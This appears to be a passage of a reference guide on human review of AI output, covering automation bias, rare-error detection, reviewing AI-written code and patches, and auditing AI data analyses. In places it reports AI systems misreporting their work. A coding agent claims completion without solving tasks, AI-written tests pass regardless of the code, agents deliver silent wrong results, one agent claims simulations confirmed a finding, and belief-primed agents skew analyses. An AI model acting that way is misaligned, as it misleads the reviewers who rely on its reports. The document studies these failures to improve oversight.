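In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who work in pathology, including pathologists and trainees. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they did it again with an AI system's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

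One form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of that threshold. Of the 560 estimates that participants made with AI, 38 had changed from correct to incorrect in line with incorrect advice, and 29 had changed from incorrect to correct in line with correct advice. Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 occurred under the countdown and 19 without it, or about 7% of estimates in each condition.

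The mistakes were larger under pressure, though. Among the harmful changes, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That gap could still be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and a wide spread. The evidence for greater reliance on the AI is firmer because it comes from all the estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose significantly, from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

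The AI system also reduced the effect of time pressure. When participants worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not a significant change. The system therefore reduced the average error even though most of the reversals it prompted were for the worse, which a department that tracked only the average would have missed.

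The 7% figure may overstate automation bias. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may come from the ordinary inconsistency of people who estimate the same image twice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* analyses the same experiment further. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate did, and the countdown increased the AI's influence. Participants relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been confident when working alone, but they relied on it more if they felt more confident while using it. A reviewer's confidence in an answer reached with the AI's help is therefore weak evidence that they have checked it independently.

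### When reliance helps and when it hurts

In both the face-matching and the pathology studies, people formed their own judgement before they saw the AI's answer, which many reviewers never do. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave let participants consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 when it was wrong.

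The second experiment added time pressure, which made participants less accurate. A chatbot that was right offset some of that loss, but one that was wrong reduced accuracy whether or not participants were hurried.

Together, the experiments suggest that pressure has two effects. It makes people worse at the task, which does harm wherever the result depends on their own judgement. It can also make them rely more on the AI, which helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong.

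Average accuracy can hide the harm done by wrong advice. Given the gains and losses in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time. Even a very unreliable adviser looks useful by that measure, because the problems were hard for people working alone.

Researchers do not always find that people rely more on AI when they have less time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that time pressure only marginally increased over-reliance when the AI's answer came after the person's own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's recommendation. One possible reason is that considering advice takes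 time, which a very short deadline may not allow.

Thinking longer does not necessarily make people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject the AI's advice when it was wrong, but also when it was right. That looks more like a greater readiness to reject any advice than a better ability to spot errors. This is only a correlation, however, and people may have taken longer because they already disagreed with the AI. Higher stakes also made people take longer, but they then tended to follow incorrect advice more often.

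### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of these experiments used lay people or quick visual judgements. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that is closer to reviewing a written analysis. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

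One group received all six recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of them. Other physicians, who did not know the group assignments, then scored each participant's reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

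Half of the second group's recommendations were still sound. If the errors did no harm outside the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than working alone. Part of the difference may come from missing the help that sound advice would have given. The trial also didn't vary the time limit. Physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than the seconds in the other experiments, and had taken a course on AI's weaknesses, but many still followed wrong advice.

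*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. This suggests that part of the problem is that reviewers have difficulty knowing which outputs to doubt.

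Professionals also catch some kinds of AI error much more often than others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second readers of mammograms corrected the AI system in 63% of cases where it had flagged large harmless calcium deposits as suspicious, but in only 21% (9 of 42) where it had flagged harmless masses. A team's overall catch rate can therefore hide a type of error that the team usually accepts.

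### When errors become rare

In these two trials, the physicians in the flawed-advice groups were given erroneous advice in half of their cases. The best current systems err far less often on many tasks, which should make their outputs safer but also changes how people look for errors.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of baggage images and mammograms and in tests of spotting road hazards.

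People miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because their threshold for reporting one rises. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when half of the images contained a target, participants found 58% of the targets and raised false alarms on 2% of the other images. When only a tenth did, they found 40% and raised false alarms on 0.4%. Sensitivity calculated from these group averages barely changes, from about 2.3 to 2.4, while the threshold rises from 0.93 to 1.45.

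*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no significant effect on sensitivity. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices, and time limits did not significantly affect the shift towards reluctance. The average shift is probably somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, but its direction was consistent.

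Some of this reluctance is reasonable. A reviewer should reject an output when the expected harm of letting it through exceeds the expected harm of rejecting it. With sensitivity *d*′ and error rate *q*, the best threshold is

c = (1/d′) ln[((1 − q)/q) × (harm of a false rejection/harm of an escaped error)]

Suppose an escaped error does 20 times as much harm as a false rejection. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.58, the best threshold is close to 0 when 5% of outputs are faulty, and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors. If the error rate falls to 1%, the best threshold rises to 0.62 and the catch rate falls to 75%. Delay also raises the best threshold if waiting for a replacement makes a false rejection more harmful, so the reviewer should be more willing to let a doubtful output pass.

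So a catch rate can fall without reviewers becoming careless, and an organisation can't measure it once and assume it will still hold after the AI improves. The first section's example assumed the reviewer would still catch 70% of errors when the error rate fell from 5% to 1%. If the threshold instead rises by 0.5, roughly the shift in the experiment above, the reviewer catches about 5 of the 10 errors in every 1,000 outputs, compared with 35 of 50 before the AI improved.

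The better system is still safer overall. Even if the reviewer caught nothing, only 10 errors would escape, compared with 15 before. The danger is that people will give the system higher-stakes decisions because they believe the reviewer will still catch 70% of its errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI model rarely errs.

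Reviewers may be particularly likely to miss very rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection depended on how often each particular item appeared, and fell in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If reviewers behave the same way, they may reliably catch an AI system's common mistakes and still miss an unusual one, even when errors as a whole are not especially rare.

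Some misses come from haste. People who rarely find a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and sometimes realise just after answering that they saw one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that letting people correct their last answer prevented many of these misses. A short delay before an approval takes effect might help in the same way, but only with errors the reviewer has noticed.

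Adding reviewers does not always reduce errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But it did not reduce misses in one experiment where only 10% of cases were positive, because individuals missed more than half of the positive cases and a majority vote repeats a mistake that most people make.

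Planting known errors mainly helps reviewers catch errors of the same kind. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026) mixed extra trials with known targets into a letter search and told participants afterwards whether they had answered correctly. Participants then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials.

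It is less clear how strongly rarity affects someone reviewing code or a statistical model. The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined involved visual searches, and the shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who approves a forecast may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether it was right. Without that feedback, the effect can disappear. In some categorization tasks it reverses, and people start to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. A reviewer who seldom sees a real error could similarly start to treat harmless oddities as errors, which would mean more false rejections and, under a deadline, more delay.

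## Reviewing AI-written code against a deadline

Unlike someone reading an X-ray or a diagnosis, a code reviewer can run the code and see what happens. They can often also release it to a few users first and withdraw it if it fails. Under a deadline, the reviewer should start with the checks most likely to change the decision, so that the review is still useful if time runs out.

| Step | What is lost if there is no time for it |
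|---|---|
| 1. Establish what the change is for and what it can break | The reviewer can't recognise a change that works but does the wrong thing |
| 2. Read the riskiest part | Only the tests stand between users and the most harmful errors |
| 3. Run the change and its tests | The decision rests on how the code looks |
| 4. Check that the tests could fail | A passed test may mean nothing |
| 5. Confirm that the team can undo the change | A brief fault may do lasting damage |
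| 6. Approve, narrow or refuse | The software's default setting, or whoever is most impatient, decides |

### The steps in practice

The reviewer should learn the code's purpose from the original request or bug report, because the pull request description may repeat the author's misunderstanding. They should then find out what else depends on the code, because a reviewer who checks only whether a fix solves the problem can miss what it breaks elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer whose team merged an AI-written fix that solved the problem but broke how people normally viewed their mail.

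The riskiest code usually handles logins, payments, deletions or outside input, and in a pull request that touches forty files, it may be in two of them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the early 1990s Knight and Myers divided inspections into phases, each limited to a single property. A reviewer with ten minutes can manage one such phase, for example by tracing every outside input to the database. They should also note which files nobody read, so that the next person doesn't assume the approval covers everything.

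Automated tests can run while the reviewer reads the code, so it makes sense to start them first. The reviewer can then try the change by hand, first on the case it is meant to fix and then on an awkward one, such as an empty file or a very long name. An AI agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence that the code works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

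AI systems often write the tests as well as the code, and some of those tests would pass whatever the code did. The reviewer can check quickly by running the new test on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the changed code, where it should pass. A test that passes both times doesn't test the change. If the change reorganises code without altering what it does, the reviewer can break a line and see whether any test fails.

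Restoring the old code is usually easy, but it doesn't bring back deleted records or recall emails already sent. A change to a database therefore needs a rollback plan, ideally one that somebody has tried. A reviewer with only a few minutes should ask about the plan early in the review. If the team can undo a change in a minute, they can accept more doubt about the rest of it.

Under a deadline, the best decision is often to approve only part of the change. For example, the reviewer might accept the three lines that fix a fault and leave out the cleanup the AI added to the same pull request. The team should also agree beforehand what happens if nobody decides in time.

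### How fast people can read code

Formal code inspection dates from 1976, when Fagan introduced a procedure with assigned roles, individual preparation, a meeting and a check of the corrections. Fagan reported that it found up to 80% of errors before testing began. The procedure was slow, and researchers soon asked which parts were necessary. Votta found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, and Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Kamalı and colleagues say these results helped lead to today's reviews, in which people comment separately and usually finish within hours or a day.

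A reviewer with little time can therefore skip the meeting and lose little. But the inspectors in these studies read code written by people, often with the author present, so the results can't establish a safe reading speed for AI-written pull requests.

Simple arithmetic shows when there isn't time to read all the code. At an assumed ten lines a minute, 300 lines take half an hour and 3,000 take five hours. A reviewer who approves 3,000 lines after half an hour has either read a tenth of them or skimmed them all. It is better to make that choice knowingly, and to pick a tenth to read in full.

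AI-written changes may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code. Each round adds both reading and waiting time.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues give the most detailed account of how reviewers are coping. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and, in July and August 2026, surveyed 2,590 more. Respondents reported how often they ran into various problems and whether these had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI.

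| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Some of the pressure comes from colleagues. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Many respondents had adapted, with 71% saying their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreeing. That can be a sensible use of scarce time if something else reliably catches low-level mistakes, but it is riskier when reviewers do it only because they can no longer read everything.

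Respondents also chose the two most helpful measures from those they had used or seen. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%). Both leave the reviewer less to do in the limited time available. These are opinions, and nobody tested whether the measures improved the catch rate. About 9% of those invited took part, all from one company, and they compared the present with their memory of the past.

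Rahman and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 239 people in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked how willing respondents were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated tests. For low-risk tidying-up, 86% were willing if a person had written the change and 74% if an AI system had. The gap was largest for reorganised code that was supposed to behave exactly as before, which 52% would accept from a person and 20% from an AI system. This caution makes sense because tests often miss small changes in behaviour. For security-sensitive code, few would accept a change from either a person (8%) or an AI system (5%).

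The survey probably overstates the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second and, unlike the first, referred to additional explanation by a human. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, and they might be less strict when a colleague is waiting for an answer.

The most common change in habits that respondents described was checking more actively, for example by running AI-written changes themselves and inspecting the tests. One complained that AI writes many tests that prove nothing but make coverage look perfect. Others now ask for a test that fails before the change and passes after it, or for a rollback plan.

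A third study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), examines what developers argue in public. The researchers collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used AI to analyse a sample of 3,100, and built a theory of 67 links between causes and effects. In one chain, reviewers with a heavier load read less closely and so miss more errors. In another, tired reviewers lose the motivation to look. These links are hypotheses to test. The sources over-represent enthusiastic early adopters and include companies with products to sell.

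Agarwal and colleagues also examined activity on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Over half of the AI-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for human-written ones. The drop may not reflect growing caution, because in many cases the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the AI for the change. If such reviews don't count as independent, AI-written changes receive less independent review than human-written ones.

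### Why a good description can mislead

The survey at the software company found that authors have become worse at explaining their changes, even though their descriptions now give better context. This is probably because AI writes many of the descriptions. A clear description used to be some evidence of care, because an author had to understand the change to write it, but an author can now submit one without having read the code.

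Suppose that 10% of pull requests are faulty, and that developers write clear descriptions for 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones. A pull request with a clear description then has only a 4% chance of being faulty, so a reviewer can reasonably spend less time on it. If AI writes a clear description for every pull request, the chance stays at 10%, and a reviewer who still spends less time because the description is clear is trusting it too much.

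An AI system's description of its code can also direct attention away from an error. A system that has misunderstood the request may write code that does the wrong thing and then describe that code accurately. The reviewer compares the two, finds that they agree and approves the change, although comparing either one with the original request would have exposed the error.

Clean code can have a similar effect. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and others described senior colleagues approving code that looked professional but contained subtle bugs. According to the theory, scepticism can counteract this but slows reviews.

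In Rahman and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for putting off or skipping an AI-written pull request was a vague or generic description, chosen by 65%. Asking for better descriptions won't solve the problem, because an author can have the AI write them. A stronger test is to ask the author a question, such as what happens if the new code receives the same request twice. If the author has to ask the AI, the reviewer knows that no person has yet understood the change.

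### The emergency patch

A security patch is the hardest case because the people who must install it usually didn't write it and can't reduce its scope, and refusing it leaves them open to attack.

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). By October 2026, the security firm Calif had used AI to build working attacks. Because attackers' tools improve, a decision to leave a bug alone needs a date for another look.

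Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines. A small group kept the repair secret for about ten weeks, until details leaked and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers made their first attempts on October 17, four days before the official fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after the release.

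At ten lines a minute, one person would have needed about 17 hours to read the new code once. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day just working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had been installed. An up-to-date list of what each server runs would have saved them more time than reading the code faster.

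An operator in this position has to rely on PHP's maintainers for the code itself. They can still confirm that the patch is genuine, install it on a copy of the site, restart the copy and try the functions that matter most, such as logging in and paying. They also need a fallback other than removing the patch, which would reopen the security hole. Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told operators to patch at once or take their systems offline.

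By the end of October, the feared mass break-ins had mostly not happened. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of break-ins, because the rush to patch may have prevented more.

Hurried patching can itself cause failures, and people suspected it in a run of outages in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the official explanations. Microsoft traced its November 11 outage partly to a failed server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights on November 13 after a malfunction in its network. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

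An official linked only one of these outages to the PHP patches. The National Security Agency said that an internal network went down on November 17 during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the agency. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

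### How long to review a patch

The checking-time rule from earlier in this reference can balance these two dangers. As an invented example, suppose each hour without a patch carries a 0.5% chance of a break-in that would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the operator uses. The expected loss from waiting is then 5 per hour. The patch has a 4% chance of containing a fault that would cause a loss of 200, so the expected loss from installing it unread is 8. If there is a fault, the reviewer takes an hour on average to find it.

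After *t* hours of review, the expected cost is

5t + 8e^(−t)

The first term is the risk of a break-in during the review, and the second is the risk of a fault the reviewer missed. The total is lowest if the reviewer stops after ln(8/5) = 0.47 hours, or about 28 minutes.

The review lowers the expected loss only slightly, from 8 to 7.35, and still misses 62.5% of any faults. A two-hour review would catch most faults but raise the expected loss to about 11, which is worse than installing the patch unread.

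The best review time depends heavily on the risk of attack. It is zero when the risk is 0.8% per hour or more. If the operator can halve the original risk by limiting access to the site, the best review time rises to 70 minutes, though limiting access has its own drawbacks. The risk can also change quickly, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw.

The calculation assumes that the operator can correct a fault as soon as the reviewer finds it. If a correction takes four hours, the site stays exposed during that time, so finding a fault saves only 180. The best review time then falls to 22 minutes. If a correction takes 15 hours or more, there is no point in looking for a fault before installing the patch.

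A staged release is a better option: the operator installs the patch on a tenth of the servers and watches them for half an hour before installing it on the rest. Suppose this trial reveals three quarters of faults, and a fault revealed this way costs 20 instead of 200. The average cost of a fault falls to 65, so the expected cost of an unread patch falls from 8 to 2.6. Delaying the trial to read the patch would cost 5 per hour and save at most 2.6, so the trial should start at once.

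The reviewer can read the patch while the trial runs. The table is based on the assumptions that the risk of a break-in does not fall until every server has the patch, and that the reviewer's chance of finding a fault does not depend on whether the trial finds it.

| Plan | Cost of waiting | Cost of faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install everywhere unread | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Review for 28 minutes, then install everywhere | 2.35 | 5.0 | 7.35 |
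| Review for two hours, then install everywhere | 10.0 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Half-hour trial, no reading | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Half-hour trial with reading alongside | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Staging removes the need for the 28-minute review before the first installation, and cuts the total cost by 40% if the reviewer reads the patch during the trial. If the trial were less effective, so that a fault still cost 150 on average, for example, the reviewer should spend about 11 minutes reading the patch before the trial.

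A trial reveals only faults that appear on the chosen servers while somebody is watching. The first tenth should therefore include each important type of server, and the operator should restart them during the trial, since some systems fail only when they restart. Even a long trial can miss a fault that a later event triggers. Microsoft had been installing its network fix since the summer, but the defect contributed to an outage only in November.

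## Reviewing an AI-run data analysis or statistical model

A code reviewer who suspects a fault can often run the program and see it fail. Rerunning a data analysis usually just produces the same number, and the reviewer has nothing to compare it with because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Automated tests can confirm that the code calculates an average correctly, but not that it averaged the right rows.

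*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other. The code ran without an error message and produced a neat table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless.

### Where silent errors enter

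Silent errors can enter at every stage of an analysis, beginning with how the model interprets the question. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave an AI model 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company and asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model tested only $1,000, so it didn't answer the question about the whole range.

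Data can go missing without anyone noticing. One agent that Yan and colleagues examined lost a year of data by combining two tables and keeping only the years present in both. A filter for "United States" finds nothing in a column that uses "USA". Gaps are harder to notice when the data never reached the file, as with infections that laboratories have not yet reported.

The quantity also needs a definition that fits the problem. In the Italian vaccination study from the first section, the software's standard measure of the attack rate (the share of people who catch the disease) did not work for a vaccine that only lowers the risk of infection. Gozzi and colleagues report that the agent recognised this in all four runs and calculated the rate another way, following advice in its instructions. Without that advice, an agent might have reported the standard measure, which would still have looked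 plausible.

A wrong model can fit the data well. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiAgent, a system that draws a diagram of how people move between states such as susceptible, infected and recovered, then turns it into a simulation. If the diagram leaves out the gradual loss of immunity, nobody in the simulation can catch the disease twice. Faulty diagrams led to wrong projections in over 87% of cases. In some of the others, the projections looked right because other parameters made up for the missing part. A reviewer who only compared the curve with past case counts would approve such a model, although it could badly misjudge the effect of a booster campaign.

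The stated uncertainty is often too small. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 pupils, 50 in each of 20 schools, and a tenth of the variation in the results comes from differences between schools. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so the survey provides only as much information as about 170 pupils chosen independently (1,000 divided by 1 + 49 × 0.1). An agent that treats all 1,000 as independent will report a margin of error about 40% as wide as it should be.

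Finally, the conclusion may go further than the results. *EpidemIQs* compares its team of agents with a single agent that did the same work. In some cases, the single agent claimed simulations had confirmed that two competing viruses could coexist, when they hadn't.

Reviewers can find some of these errors without reading code. They can ask for the number of rows before and after each step, the exact definition of the result and a list of what the analysis left out. In the ranking example, they would see two tables of five rows turn into one of 25.

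### How often agents make them

Yan and colleagues tested DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 data tasks with known answers. It scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those runs (70%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem. These silent errors affected at least 38% of all tasks, and runs with partial scores may have contained more. The agent failed to deliver a result on only 84 tasks, so silent errors were almost five times as common as failures a user would notice immediately.

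Yan and colleagues then built RADAR to expose such errors while the agent is working. The agent has to submit each step in a standard form that names the tables it uses, and RADAR compares the step with what it has recorded about the data. For example, it rejects a filter for "United States" if its complete list of the column's values doesn't include "United States". If it has only a sample of the column, it allows the filter, because the value may appear elsewhere in the column. RADAR also stopped an agent from joining the two rankings until the agent specified how to pair the rows.

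With RADAR, the number of silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Among the tasks that produced an answer, errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%, and these made up more than half of the remaining silent errors. Software can detect mismatched tables more easily than it can detect that the manager meant a different group of customers. A reviewer who knows why the manager asked the question can more easily notice this second kind of error.

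Even an expert reviewer may not know the right answer. On KramaBench, one of the three sets of tasks, human experts scored 0.768 out of 1, only slightly higher than RADAR's 0.723.

Agents also make mistakes in statistical inference. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published research and statistics courses. Each task gives an agent a scientific question and a dataset, but no method. The agent has to choose a statistical test, calculate a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect) and decide whether the data support an effect.

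OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 92.9% of its attempts at the easier tasks but only 58.3% at the harder ones, where a coin toss would get 50%. The harder tasks need specialised methods or contain deliberate traps such as extreme values. GPT-5.4 was often right for the wrong reasons, as only 30.5% of its attempts at the harder tasks reached the right conclusion with roughly the right p-value. Repeating the analysis did not always help, since GPT-5.4 got 32% of the harder tasks wrong on all three attempts.

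One task was to test whether the number of mutations in a cancer was related to the purity of the tumour sample. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still used linear regression, even though such values can dominate its results, and reported a highly significant relationship. There was no significant relationship in a test that uses only the rank order of the values. A reviewer who asked for a scatter plot would probably have seen the problem within seconds.

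AI companies have released more capable models since these tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the newest ones err, but the types of mistake are still useful to know. P-Bench also treats one reference analysis as correct for each task, although Miao and colleagues accept that several methods can be defensible.

### What business users caught

Virk and Liu tested whether the people who use such analyses can find the mistakes in them. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each participant read plain-language explanations of eight AI analyses, listed their shortcomings and restated the AI's method in their own words. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants earned $8, and the three who did best earned another $6.

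Participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Virk and Liu counted how many people found each flaw but did not calculate an overall catch rate. Five of the ten participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price. Many flaws were caught by only one person, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad decision. For example, nobody objected when the AI considered only advertising budgets the company had used before, although a company can obviously spend more. Most people also missed that the AI had ignored seasonal effects, a basic marketing concept, when it explained peaks in sales.

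Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because they were buried in paragraphs of text. In a second survey, with 18 people, they divided each explanation into separate steps. Eight of the nine participants who saw only the steps noticed the price mistake, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternatives for every step. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical, but on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to rule out chance, but separate steps take little effort to provide and make it easier to compare each decision with the original question.

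Some participants wanted concrete figures instead of abstract measures. In one task, the AI had chosen a sales model because of its low mean squared error of about 134 million. A chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The square root of the mean squared error, about 11,600, is in the same unit as sales, so a manager could compare it with a normal week's sales to judge whether the model was accurate enough.

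### Opposite conclusions from sound analyses

Statistical training helps reviewers find faulty methods, but an analysis with no obvious fault can still mislead them. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. One question was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short statement of its belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, with no request for a particular result. It then tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

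Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it reduces support. The gap between these groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and support for welfare. The agents' beliefs also shifted results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

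Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields to review 40 of the analyses. Three of them judged each analysis, without knowing that an AI agent had produced it. In 31 of the 40 cases, at least two of the three found no major error, and the analyses that passed came from both sides. The reviewers had only a summary of the method, about as detailed as in a published paper, so they couldn't have caught mistakes in the code. They also often disagreed, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

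The agents' records show that those with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. When a simple model linked immigration with lower support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated the link as evidence of an effect, while an agent with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to other differences between countries and adjusted for them. Both responses are defensible, but they led the agents to try different models next. The gap between their results grew over the ten rounds, and grew further when each agent chose which model to report.

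A reviewer who sees only the final report can judge whether its method is sound, but not how many others the analyst tried. Suppose there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of appearing to find one. An analyst who runs 20 independent analyses and reports the most striking has a 64% chance of a false finding (1 − 0.95^20), but could submit the same report as an analyst who ran only one. The actual figure would be lower than 64% because analyses of the same data are not independent.

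### Running many versions

Miao and colleagues' remedy is to run many analyses and see where the reported result falls among them. AI agents with different beliefs analyse the data, and the researchers keep every version that passes review, including those the agents decided not to report. The m-value then measures how unusual the reported result is:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

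If 12 of 1,000 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.024. A low value does not prove the analysis wrong, but its author should explain why they chose such an unusual method.

For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed an AI system's review, and 71% of them found a negative effect. The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The middle 95% of the results spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader who saw one report and its margin of error would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty. The whole set cost about $100 to produce.

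*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 4,946 analyses of three datasets. The researchers specified exactly which quantity the agents should estimate, and a separate AI auditor examined the full record of each analysis, including the code. About 67% of the analyses passed the audit, but their conclusions still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

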